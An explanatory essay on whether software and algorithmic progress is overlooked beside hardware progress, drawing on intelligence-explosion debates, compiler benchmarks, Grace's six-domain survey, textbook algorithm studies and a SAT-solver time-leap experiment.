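# Is software progress overlooked beside hardware progress, and what would that mean for how close intelligence is to optimal?

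## What is the claim that software progress is overlooked?

Hardware and software progress have both helped computers do far more today than they did fifty years ago. *Hardware progress* means building machines that do more computation per second, per dollar or per unit of energy. *Software progress* means getting better results from the same amount of computation, through better algorithms, data, training methods or code. The claim is that people notice hardware progress much more easily than software progress, so anyone who relies on visible progress to estimate how much better intelligence could become will guess too low.

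The claim has no obvious founding text. Several writers each state part of it, mostly in the debate over whether machines could quickly improve themselves. Together, the parts form an argument that none of these writers quite makes in full.

### Terms and a small example

Suppose a task once needed 100 units of computation and ran on a machine that performed one unit a second, so it took 100 seconds. A new algorithm needs only 10 units, and the machine is now 5 times faster, so the task takes 2 seconds and runs 50 times faster. Hardware contributed a factor of 5 and software a factor of 10. The software factor is the *efficiency gain*, the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed result has fallen. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is to count doublings, about 3.3 from software and 2.3 from hardware. Someone who knew only the machine's specifications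 would have expected the task to take 20 seconds.

*Effective compute* is the computation actually used multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. If the new program runs on the new machine for the full 100 seconds, the machine performs 500 units of computation. With an efficiency gain of 10, that is 5,000 units of effective compute, the amount the old program would need to do the same work. In machine learning the unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (a single arithmetic step on numbers that can have a fractional part), and researchers count the total FLOP used to train a model.

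Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the same product in its newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The essay also describes a graph of capability against training computation, in which better software moves the curve to the left. A developer can then reach the same capability with less computation, or a higher capability with the same amount. This assumes that the curve moves by the same factor everywhere, but some important gains seem to grow with the amount of computation. A figure for such a *scale-dependent gain* should therefore include the amount of computation at which it applies.

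Strictly, *algorithmic progress* is only the part of software progress due to better algorithms, but many papers use the phrase for all software progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, used it this way when it announced a report by Katja Grace. The announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, defines the term as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware. Epoch AI also uses the phrase in the broader sense, but concedes that it is probably a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data.

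Some software progress can't readily be measured as an efficiency gain. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes efficiency improvements (the same performance for less computation) from capability improvements (things earlier systems did badly or not at all). Its example of a capability improvement is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting its language model GPT-3.5 to hold informative conversations and giving it an intuitive interface. The result was plainly better for users. But an efficiency gain compares the computation needed to get the same result before and after an improvement, so it can't be calculated when no earlier system could get that result.

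### Where the question came from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon surveyed the idea in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). A system can use its intellectual work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and each of these increases the intellectual work it can do next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a MIRI technical report, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how large these returns are and whether they are large enough to keep the process going. The post that announced the report, *New report*, presents it as a successor to the "AI Foom Debate", in which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued about an intelligence explosion.

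Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. At a k of 1.0006, the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge only after a delay, and without them k would have been below one. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but the reactor shows that a small difference in the return can determine whether a process dies out or runs away.

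He then sketched what different returns would mean for intelligence. In a "fizzle", the easy improvements run out fast. If an amount of work w spent on self-improvement returns only log(w), then reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), which is hardly more. If w is a million, the first round yields about 13.8 (using natural logarithms) and the second adds roughly a hundred-thousandth. "Combustion" resembles ordinary economic growth, with machines gradually taking over more of the thinking. In an "explosion", a machine improves itself on short timescales, by rewriting its own software or getting hold of existing computers, before anyone has built a new chip factory.

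Software matters most in an intelligence explosion, because a better program can run on existing machines at once. Forethought holds hardware constant and asks whether AI systems that automate AI research could still produce accelerating progress through software alone. It says sceptics often ask instead whether machines could build better chips fast enough. The difference matters in practice because most proposals for governing AI would regulate computer hardware.

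How far such a process could go depends on the *remaining room*, the factor by which the best possible software would outperform present software on the same hardware. Whether it speeds up or peters out depends on the *returns to software research*, the number of doublings of software efficiency from each doubling of cumulative research effort. Epoch AI explains that in the model most analysts use, the feedback loop accelerates if returns are above 1. Returns are estimated from past software progress, so counting only half the doublings of efficiency would halve the estimate.

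### The argument in steps

Put together from these writers, the argument runs as follows.

1. People judge how near intelligence is to optimal partly from how much progress they have seen so far. (Empirical: a claim about how people reason.)
2. Researchers and companies measure and report hardware gains more fully than software gains. This difference is the *visibility gap*. (Empirical.)
3. People who rely on the record do not correct for the gap. (Empirical, and usually left unstated.)
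4. So they underestimate what better software has already done. (Inference.)
5. So they also underestimate what better software may still do. (Inference, with the added assumption that large gains in the past are a sign of large gains to come.)

Arguments from past progress are easy to find. One is *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("foom" is slang for very sudden self-improvement). It cites a paper on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, which found that compiler research between about 1970 and 2001 made typical programs heavy in integer arithmetic run 3.3 times faster and those heavy in floating-point arithmetic 8.1 times faster, or roughly 4 and 7 percent a year. Better chips brought much larger gains, and databases also seemed to have improved largely through hardware. Partly on this evidence, the post concludes that there is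 a decent chance a self-improving machine would grow smoothly and fairly slowly.

A calculation in the same post depends heavily on its choice of unit. In it, AI research begins in 2000 and produces, in 2080, a machine as able as the whole research community. The software then embodies 80 years of research and gains one more each year, about 1.3 percent, which gives a doubling time of around 58 years. But a year of research is a measure of effort, not of how well the resulting program performs. If efficiency had doubled every year for those 80 years, a machine that kept up the community's pace would double it again in one year. The forecast is slow because it counts software progress in years of research, and correcting it would require a good measurement of software gains.

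Evidence that people overlook software is weaker. OpenAI found in 2020 that training a neural network to the level of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image-recognition system, took 44 times less computation than in 2012. Moore's law, the long-running trend toward cheaper and denser chips, would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. According to *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, another forum post, the result surprised many people because AI is commonly said to have advanced mostly by applying more computation to rather dumb algorithms. Epoch AI's essay similarly claims that only a handful of people grasp how much software progress matters. Both are impressions from writers who already think software is important, which is much weaker evidence than a survey of what people believe.

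The measurement gap itself has somewhat better support. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), published in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, claims to provide the first systematic, quantitative evidence that algorithms are among the most important sources of improvement in computing. Grace had already gathered figures for six fields in her MIRI report, so the paper's claim to be first holds only if her report doesn't count as systematic. Even so, 2021 is late for a first systematic survey, since the chip industry had long been charting its own progress.

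Step 5 is the one I would expect a careful sceptic to attack.

A commenter under *Why AI may not foom* pointed out that efficiency has a ceiling. A program at 25 percent of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice, whether earlier programmers had sped it up tenfold or a thousandfold. Past gains are informative about how much room remains only when nobody knows the present efficiency, as with intelligence. Even then, large past gains may mean either that many improvements remain or that researchers have already found most of them.

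*Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on Hanson's blog, raises a different objection. It suggests that hardware gains may cause algorithm gains. If so, algorithm progress would slow whenever hardware progress did, and a machine that could change only its own algorithms would be less likely to make huge gains, however impressive past software progress turned out to be. The post offers this as one possible explanation and invites others.

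### Three meanings of "close to optimal"

Sometimes the optimum is a proven mathematical limit. A program that computes the determinant of an arbitrary n-by-n table of numbers has to read all n² entries, so it needs at least n² steps. When known algorithms already come close to such a limit, we can use the proof to work out how much room for improvement is left, without looking at the history of progress.

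"Optimal" can also mean the best design for given hardware, which is what the commenter who brought up the ceiling on efficiency had in mind. For any given task, machine and measure, such as speed or energy, some program does best. That program counts as 100 percent efficient, though there is no general method for finding it. The room left for improvement is the gap between existing programs and this one. For intelligence, the gap is hard even to define, because it depends on which tasks count and how to weigh them.

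A third reading of "optimal" is the most capable mind physically possible on any hardware. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, a factor of a trillion. Better chip technology might add about 6 more before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Making more chips might add another 5 using energy captured on Earth, and about 9 beyond that using the sun's entire output. A mind could therefore be nearly the best possible on its own chips and still fall far short of what is physically possible.

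The argument that software progress is overlooked mainly concerns the best design for given hardware. It has no bearing on a theorem about determinants, which doesn't depend on how well anyone has recorded past progress. It is less relevant to the physical maximum, which depends on chips and energy as much as on programs.

### What "publication bias" covers

The visibility gap can be called a publication bias in the loose sense that one kind of progress gets less reporting than another. In the strict sense, publication bias means that whether a result is published depends on what it shows, as when a journal publishes a trial in which a drug worked and the trial in which it failed goes unpublished. Software gains can go unseen without that kind of selection.

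Often nobody has measured the gains from software, as with the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. A company may also know exactly how much its new training method saves but keep the figure secret. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know how much computation went into a model, and that public data on post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training, are too sparse to establish a reliable trend. Readers can overlook even a published result if they have already decided that hardware drives progress.

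Publication bias in the strict sense may well exaggerate software progress rather than hide it. MIRI's summary of Grace's report gives an example from SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be made true. Their performance in recent competitions had improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. Retrospective surveys showed significantly faster progress, but on problems chosen after the fact, which makes software progress look faster than it is.

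## Why have hardware gains been easier to see than software gains?

Hardware gains have been easier to see partly because hardware has standard units. A chip maker can count a chip's transistors, measure its arithmetic speed in FLOP per second and quote a price, and anyone can compare those figures with last year's without knowing what people use the chips for. *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008) compares two Intel processors. The 8080 of 1974 had 4,500 transistors and ran at 2 megahertz, while the Core 2 Duo of 2006 had 291 million and ran at 2.93 gigahertz. In 32 years, the transistor count had risen about 65,000-fold and the clock speed about 1,500-fold.

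The hardware trend also has a name, Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. According to Our World in Data, transistor counts have doubled about every two years for more than half a century. People now use the name for other quantities too. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) applies it to processing power, with a doubling time of 18 months. The article is about a second named trend, Koomey's law, in which the energy efficiency of computers doubles at about the same pace.

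The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993 and publishes a new list every June and November. Each machine runs High Performance Linpack, a program that solves a huge system of linear equations. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the score of the current leader, in Shenzhen, as 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 billion billion operations a second. A machine's owners can tune the program, but the rules prescribe how many operations the solution takes, so they can't raise their score with an algorithm that needs fewer, such as one using Strassen's method of multiplying matrices.

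Software gains rarely fit into a series like this, because their size depends on the task and often on the size of the input. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, John Wentworth describes an algorithm Facebook had published to estimate how close a user was to each friend by looking at their mutual friends. For a user with n friends, the work grew as n⁴, and Wentworth found a way to make it grow as n². Ignoring constant factors, the speedup is n², which is 100 for someone with 10 friends and 250,000 for someone with 500. The efficiency gain therefore has no single value, and it can't be used to estimate gains on other tasks, such as sorting a list or forecasting the weather.

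### Who feels the gain

For about thirty years, according to Larus, processors became 40 to 50 percent faster each year at running ordinary step-by-step programs. All software benefited, without programmers having to change anything. Someone who bought a new computer noticed the difference in every program at once and knew what it had cost.

A better algorithm helps only the people who run it, and often nobody else hears about it. As a student, Wentworth simulated a chemical reaction that oscillates inside a cell. His program was slow, so the supervising professor suggested booking time on a supercomputer. Wentworth instead spent three days rewriting and tuning the program in C, which gives the programmer closer control of the machine. The new version ran about a hundred times faster, and he got his results on a laptop in an hour. The supercomputer centre would presumably have kept a record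 of a booking, but the only public trace of the rewrite is an anecdote in a forum post.

Hardware's advantage here has shrunk. Around 2004, heat from chips stopped clock speeds from rising, and designers began using the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip. A program that does one thing after another gains nothing from a second processor until someone rewrites it. Larus reported optimistic estimates that a single processor would improve by only 10 to 15 percent a year.

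Some software gains are also counted as hardware gains. The SPEC benchmarks, which the industry uses to compare processors, time real programs, so the score depends on the compiler as well as the chip. Larus found that the best integer scores rose 52-fold over about a decade, close to the 57-fold that a doubling every two years would have produced. He credited compilers with a small part of the rise, but anyone who treats the scores as a measure of chips alone would attribute all of it to hardware.

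### Programs that grow with their machines

New features and extra layers of code can also hide software gains. Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed for a task tenfold, while these additions multiply the whole program's computation by twenty. Users see a program that needs twice as much computation as before, with no indication that one part of it has improved.

Wirth (1995), a designer of programming languages, complained about this growth in *A Plea for Lean Software*. Around 1970 a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory. By 1995 program editors needed a hundred times as much, though they still mainly inserted, deleted and moved text. Intel's processors had become 335 times more powerful between 1978 and 1993, and Wirth thought that only such gains kept modern software usable. He quoted a "law", now called Wirth's law, that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware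 gets faster. He credited it to Reiser and remarked that such laws are too general to prove or refute.

Wirth's law is probably too strong if taken literally. Larus compared the minimum systems that Microsoft recommended for versions of Windows from 3.1 to Vista. Processor and memory requirements rose about as fast as transistor counts, which suggests that software's demands kept pace with hardware gains rather than outpacing them. The recommended minimum is an indirect measure, though, because Microsoft's developers wanted to raise it while its marketers wanted to keep it low so that more people could buy the product.

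Larus had better evidence about the computing resources that particular choices use. He wrote the same trivial program, which prints a greeting, in C and in the newer language C#. The C# version occupied about five times as much memory. He also cited a study of a business application in which converting a single date between formats took 268 calls to other pieces of code and created 70 objects in memory. But he didn't regard all of this as waste, because newer languages make programming faster and less error-prone, and users had come to expect windows, good fonts and spelling checkers. He wrote that no one had systematically measured how much of the hardware gain went to each of these.

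Some of the gain went into saving programmers' time. *Yannis's Law*, a short web page, proposes half-seriously that programmer productivity doubles every six years. Its author, after more than 15 years of programming, felt sure of reproducing a competent programmer's work from 15 years earlier in a small fraction of the time it originally took. This is one person's impression, but it describes a real kind of progress that a test of running speed would miss or even show as a loss.

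Meanwhile, the failures of software were easy to see. Slater (1998), a columnist for the trade journal *Microprocessor Report*, pointed out that software crashed far more often than hardware broke down. He also thought personal computers were probably already fast enough to run a truly useful writing assistant, but that nobody knew how to write one. If he was right, software was limiting what people could do with their hardware. Users could tell that such a program was missing, but they had no figure for how much existing programs had improved.

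### Why compilers looked so slow

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting offered a gloomy counterpart to Moore's law, in which advances in compilers double computing power every 18 years. He suggested checking this by compiling programs with and without the compiler's optimisations and comparing their running times. The ratio should show everything that optimisation has contributed. If it is about 4 after about 36 years of compiler research, optimisation has doubled computing power twice, or once every 18 years. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, pointed out that Proebsting had picked these two numbers to give 18 years, an echo of the 18 months in Moore's law.

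Scott then ran the experiment on a workstation with SPEC95, a standard set of test programs. He compiled the unoptimised versions himself and took the optimised scores from the manufacturer, which had an incentive to report high ones. On average, optimisation made the integer programs 3.3 times faster and the floating-point programs 8.1 times faster, the two figures that *Why AI may not foom* relied on. The speedups ranged from 2.4 to 5.0 across the eight integer programs and from 3.5 to 17.3 across the nine floating-point ones. Scott counted from 1955 rather than about 1970, so his yearly rates are lower than that post's, at 2.8 percent for integer programs and 4.9 percent for floating-point ones, compared with 60 percent for hardware.

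A later, much rougher test was no more favorable to compilers. A blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compared versions of the LLVM compiler released in 2010 and 2020. The newer version generally produced code that ran 10 to 20 percent faster, while Proebsting's law predicts about 50 percent over that time. It also took about twice as long to compile. The author warned readers not to make too much of the results, which came from an evening's work on a single graphics library. The library's programmers had already tuned it by hand, which may have left the compiler little to improve.

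By this measure, compiler progress does seem to have been slow. But the measure can't capture gains from better algorithms, because the optimised and unoptimised scores came from the same programs, and so from the same algorithms. A compiler has to preserve what a program does, and in practice it mostly keeps the programmer's algorithm and implements it with fewer or faster instructions.

One of Wentworth's cases shows how much this leaves out. The software library scikit-learn once contained a translation routine that counted how often each French word and each English word appeared together in matching sentences. With 30,000 words in each language, there are 900 million possible pairs, and the routine searched all the sentences for each pair. Wentworth's example has 100,000 sentence pairs, which makes 90 trillion checks. But a ten-word sentence and its ten-word translation contain only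 about 100 word pairs, so a program that goes through the sentences one at a time and counts only the pairs it finds needs about 10 million steps, 9 million times fewer. (Getting the full benefit also requires storing the counts in a way that skips the zeros.) A compiler that made the original routine 3.3 times faster would have left it with the equivalent of 27 trillion checks.

Using compilers as a proxy also has smaller problems. *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015), another blog post, relays the point that some optimisations eventually move into hardware, where they count as hardware progress. Scott also cites the computer scientist Bill Pugh, who argued that optimisation matters partly because it lets programmers use convenient language features without slowing their programs as much. A test of old benchmark programs doesn't measure that benefit.

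### Wentworth's cases and a reply

Wentworth told these stories to explain why OpenAI's image-recognition result, which surprised many people, hadn't much surprised him. Hardware and software gains are easy to mix up. One reader asked whether taking the 11-fold gain from Moore's law out of the 44-fold gain left only a factor of 4 for software. But the 44-fold gain is a cut in the number of operations, and Moore's law also makes each operation cheaper, so the two multiply to a 484-fold saving.

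His other examples include a test in which he multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers. A simple Python program took over two minutes, while a routine from the NumPy library took about 40 milliseconds, making it more than 3,000 times faster. Adding an index to a database lets a program find an entry without reading the whole table, which often makes the lookup thousands of times faster. From cases like these he concluded that rewriting a program efficiently usually makes it at least ten times faster. He wrote that methods that change how the work grows with the size of the input tend to give more than a thousandfold speedup if they are useful at all.

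Wentworth said that the stories don't justify high confidence. He picked them from his own experience, so they may overrepresent the large speedups he remembered. The speedups were also measured from inefficient starting points. NumPy's fast routine already existed when he timed the slow program, so the factor of 3,000 measures how wasteful that program was, not an improvement in the best known method. Similarly, a programmer could have written the translation routine to go through the sentences one at a time from the start.

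The stories do support the narrower claim that widely used software can contain enormous inefficiencies without many people noticing, and nobody publishes a ranking of slow library routines that would make them visible.

A commenter objected that software engineers usually held the opposite view, that code had become less efficient on average because faster machines allowed programmers to be lax. Evidence from Wirth and Larus tends to support the commenter, at least for desktop programs, although neither measured average code. Both claims can be true, because the best available method for a task can improve while the typical program wastes more computing power. Wentworth's simulation fits both descriptions. Python made it easier to write but a hundred times slower, and he recovered the speed by switching to C.

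Wentworth's argument is weaker when he credits C compilers, along with databases and JavaScript engines, with a large share of the efficiency gains. Scott's average for the C compiler he tested was 3.3, after about 45 years of research.

### What price statistics record

National accounts might offer a way around the problem of units, since they express very different goods in money, but statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quality. BEA (2000), an explanation from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, describes one method, the hedonic price index. Statisticians estimate how prices vary with a product's characteristics, such as a computer's speed and memory, and then work out how the price would have changed if those characteristics had stayed the same. If this year's computer costs as much as last year's but is twice as good on those measures, the index falls by about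 half, and the accounts record about twice as much real computer output for the same money.

Software gains are harder to measure, and many programs have no market price. When a firm writes a program for its own use, statisticians see mainly what it paid its programmers. In the US, they have relied partly on those wages to estimate software prices. Suppose a firm pays a programmer $100,000 to write a scheduling program, and the next year pays $103,000 for a similar program with a better algorithm that runs a hundred times faster. An index based on wages would show a 3 percent price rise and no increase in inflation-adjusted software output. The US figures include an adjustment for productivity, which reduces the error, but nobody can tell how much faster the programs have become without testing them.

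At a symposium that the National Academies reported in *Software, Growth, and the Future of the U.S Economy* (2006), Alan White, of the consultancy Analysis Group, said that price estimates were better for packaged software than for custom software or software that firms write themselves. He also disclosed that Microsoft had paid for most of his research with a colleague on the subject. Even a good price index for packaged software would not measure progress in algorithms, because buyers pay for features and compatibility as well as speed, and many of the best algorithms are free, so they have no price to track.

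### Peak speed and achieved speed

Hardware figures also have faults. A machine's theoretical peak is the speed it would reach if all its arithmetic units were constantly busy, and real programs fall short of it. LineShine's HPL score is about 80 percent of its 2.736 exaflop/s peak. According to Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*, the laboratory that runs El Capitan, the second-ranked machine, claims a peak of 2.821 exaflop/s. El Capitan scored 1.809 exaflop/s, or 64 percent of that peak.

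HPL is also an unusually easy test for a supercomputer, because it does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), spends much more time moving data, as many scientific programs do. The scores below, in petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s), come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

| Machine | HPL | HPCG | HPCG as a share of HPL |
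|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Even hardware doesn't have a single speed that applies to every task, so the choice of test can change which machine is faster. The supercomputer Aurora is 2.3 times faster than Fugaku on the HPL benchmark, but Fugaku is almost 3 times faster on HPCG.

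Growth in peak hardware speed is a misleading measure of how much faster programs run only if the share of peak they reach changes. If programs always reached 1 percent of peak, a hundredfold rise in peak would still make them a hundred times faster. Larus gives a reason to think the share fell for many programs in the decades before 2008. Memory access times improved by only about 7 percent a year, while processors improved by 40 to 50 percent. More recent supercomputers don't show a steady decline. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives an HPCG score of 0.3 percent of peak for Sunway TaihuLight, which led the TOP500 in 2017, and about 1 percent for LineShine.

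Software partly determines how close a machine gets to its peak performance. Dongarra reports that programs tailored to LineShine ran stencil computations, which update each point on a grid from its neighbours, up to 4.1 times faster than code that a compiler had adapted automatically. For attention, a central operation in today's language models, the average gain over the previous best was 13.6-fold. The chips were the same in both comparisons. A scientist who moves to LineShine and sees a program run much faster could easily credit the hardware with the whole gain.

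The TOP500 is also missing much of the newest hardware. In November 2026 it gained only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history, and the combined speed of all 500 machines had risen by just 4.4 percent in six months. Meanwhile, companies were buying AI chips on an enormous scale. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and concludes that the vast majority of new hardware never enters the ranking. Chip specifications are still public, but outsiders have to rely on estimates like this one for how much AI hardware exists.

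## What did studies of algorithms outside machine learning find?

One of the most quoted figures for software progress comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a report that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology sent to the White House in December 2010. A sidebar on algorithms describes a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, using the computers and algorithms of the day. By 2003 it took about a minute, a speedup of roughly 43 million times. The council attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms, citing Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation. Bloggers repeated the figures, including brianpeiris in *Algorithms Rule Performance*.

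The thousandfold gain from hardware is about 10 doublings over 15 years, or one every 18 months. The 43,000-fold gain from algorithms is about 15.4 doublings, or one every 12 months. Algorithms therefore supplied about 60 percent of the doublings.

The council didn't claim that this was typical. It introduced the model as "just one example" in the passage that StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011) reproduces. It also conceded that progress in fields such as speech recognition and translation is hard to quantify, because better algorithms there improve quality as much as speed.

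The model was a linear program, which is a problem of finding the best set of quantities, such as how much of each product to make, under limits on things like materials and labour, where every cost and limit is a weighted sum of the quantities. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought it very likely that someone had picked this model to show off a large speedup. Her report also reprints a chart by Robert Bixby, a developer of commercial solvers, that covers a broader class of linear programs. In the years before 2004, algorithms made those programs about 3,300 times faster to solve, and hardware made them 1,600 times faster. The chart doesn't give a starting date, but the hardware factor suggests a period about as long as the one for Grötschel's model. If so, Grötschel's model gained around 13 times as much from algorithms as linear programs usually did.

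### Grace's six domains

Grace called her survey a collection of first glances. She gathered existing data on fields where progress is easy to measure, mostly from competitions, rating lists and published records. Some of the data came from tests on fixed hardware. Elsewhere she subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's share from the overall improvement.

Her most detailed data came from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions for SAT solvers. The organisers reused some problems, which let her compare the best times on the same problem two years apart. For 189 industrial and handcrafted problems, the best time fell by an average of 35 percent over two years, or 19 percent a year. At that rate, solving time halves in a little over three years, which is slower than Moore's law. Times fell faster on hard problems, by 24 percent a year on those that had initially taken more than 100 seconds, compared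 with 9 percent a year on those that had taken less than one second. The 5 to 15 percent a year that MIRI quoted from her summary is lower than several of the figures in her tables.

Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Elo is a rating scale on which a player with a 100-point lead should win nearly two games in three. Grace thought hardware might explain about half of the gain, but the evidence was noisy. In 2008, for instance, a Swedish rating list switched to a faster computer around the time a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings on that list jumped for both reasons. Two other lists that hadn't changed computers also showed a large jump, so at least part of it came from the program.

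Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year. In the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65 percent of the time, and each further doubling helped less. These results are again consistent with hardware accounting for roughly half of the progress.

For physics simulations, Grace relied on a 2004 report written to make the case for funding large-scale simulation. Its charts also showed hardware and algorithms contributing about equally to progress. But in one of its examples, computers became a thousand times faster between 1970 and 1995, while better algorithms sped up simulations of spin systems (simplified models of magnets) by another factor of ten million.

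The factoring record grew from numbers of about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. But researchers also spent about ten thousand times more processor time on the later records than on those of 1990, and Grace couldn't tell how much of the progress came from algorithms.

The fastest measured progress was in mixed integer programming. A mixed integer program is a linear program in which some quantities must be whole numbers, as when an airline decides how many planes to buy. The whole-number requirement makes it much harder to solve. CPLEX, a commercial solver, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware.

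Machine learning looked like the slowest field, with shrinking gains in percentage accuracy. Grace warned that this is partly an effect of measuring progress in percentage points. Raising a translation program's accuracy from 90 to 91 percent may be worth much more to its users than raising it from 30 to 31.

Overall, she concluded that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, measured in doublings. If hardware improves a thousandfold, or about 10 doublings, software would add 5 to 10 doublings, an improvement of about 30-fold to 1,000-fold. In the White House example, the gains from algorithms were 154 percent as large, well above her range. Her own SAT data arguably fall below it if one uses the yearly rates in her summary.

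Grace expected even her range to be too high for algorithms in general. People are more likely to hear about problems that have seen fast progress, and those who write about that progress often want to make a point. Easily measured qualities may also improve faster than others, because researchers aim at them. She recommended giving more weight to competitions, where organisers choose problems before anyone knows the results, than to surveys made afterwards. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her estimate "with low confidence" and adds no newer data.

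### Algorithms in textbooks

One way to reduce this bias is to choose the algorithms without looking at how much they have improved. Sherry and Thompson did roughly this in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*. They examined coursework from 20 leading computer science programmes and then 57 textbooks, some dating back to the 1960s, to find problems that the textbook authors considered important. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem, and used 1,137 research papers to work out when each family had improved.

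An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case time complexity, which is how the number of steps grows with input size. Families averaged 1.44 improvements each. About half had seen little or no improvement, while 14 percent had improved enough to transform how and where people could use the algorithms. At moderate input sizes, 30 to 43 percent of families had matched or outpaced hardware progress. So most families with noticeable improvement kept up with hardware, but the median family did not.

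Algorithms improved more for larger inputs. If researchers improve an algorithm once in 40 years, cutting the number of steps from n² to n log₂ n, where n is the number of items in the input, the gain is a factor of n / log₂ n, which grows with n. By comparison, Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, amounts to growth of 41 percent a year.

| Items in the input | Speedup from the new algorithm | Equivalent yearly rate over 40 years |
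|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 12% |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 31% |
| 1 billion | 33 million | 54% |

The same discovery therefore falls far behind hardware for someone with a thousand items and overtakes it for someone with a billion.

Algorithms improved most on problems where the number of steps used to grow exponentially with the size of the input. If the number of steps doubles with each extra item, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. With an algorithm that needs n³ steps for n items, the same speedup lets it handle 100 times as many. No plausible hardware gain could make up for using the exponential algorithm on a large input.

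Time complexity is an imperfect guide to actual speed because it ignores constant factors and describes the worst case. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), a survey of the mathematician's work, gives an example from linear programming. The ellipsoid method has been proven to take a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, but the survey reports that nobody has made it perform satisfactorily in practice. New versions of the dual simplex algorithm, which has no such guarantee, produced what the survey calls astonishing results. A researcher who looked only at worst-case complexity would count the ellipsoid method as a breakthrough and miss the practical improvements in dual simplex.

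Some of the families that didn't improve may also have had little room to do so, because their best algorithms were already close to a proven limit.

### The time-leap experiment

A more direct approach is to run new software on an old computer and old software on a new one. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) did this with two imaginary teams. Team SW ran three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor. Team HW ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems that the three solvers in each group solved.

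| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Team SW solved slightly more problems, 94 to 80. If each team could have used its best solver for each problem, both would have solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. They also said that the exponential growth of hardware makes it tempting to overlook progress in algorithms, which is close to the claim that started this debate.

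Moving the old solvers to a new computer let them handle 27 more problems, and running new solvers on the old computer added 41, but making both changes added 138. By this measure, about half of the improvement came from the combination and can't be credited to either change alone. Part of that may be an artefact of counting solved problems. If many of the problems are of medium difficulty, a modest speedup lets a solver finish few of them and a larger one lets it finish most. But the new solvers may also have been built for new machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved only 77 problems on the old computer, fewer than either of the other new solvers, and the researchers suspected that it was tuned for modern hardware.

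The near tie also depends on the age of the solvers on Team HW. Around 2000, SAT solving went through what researchers call the CDCL revolution. Older solvers tried assignments of true and false and backtracked when they hit a contradiction. CDCL solvers also identify the cause of the contradiction and record it as a new constraint, so that they don't repeat the mistake elsewhere. All three solvers on Team HW already did this. Fichte and colleagues also tested some solvers from the earlier generation, and the best of them, SATO, solved just 19 problems on the 2019 computer, so software would have won easily if Team HW had used solvers like that.

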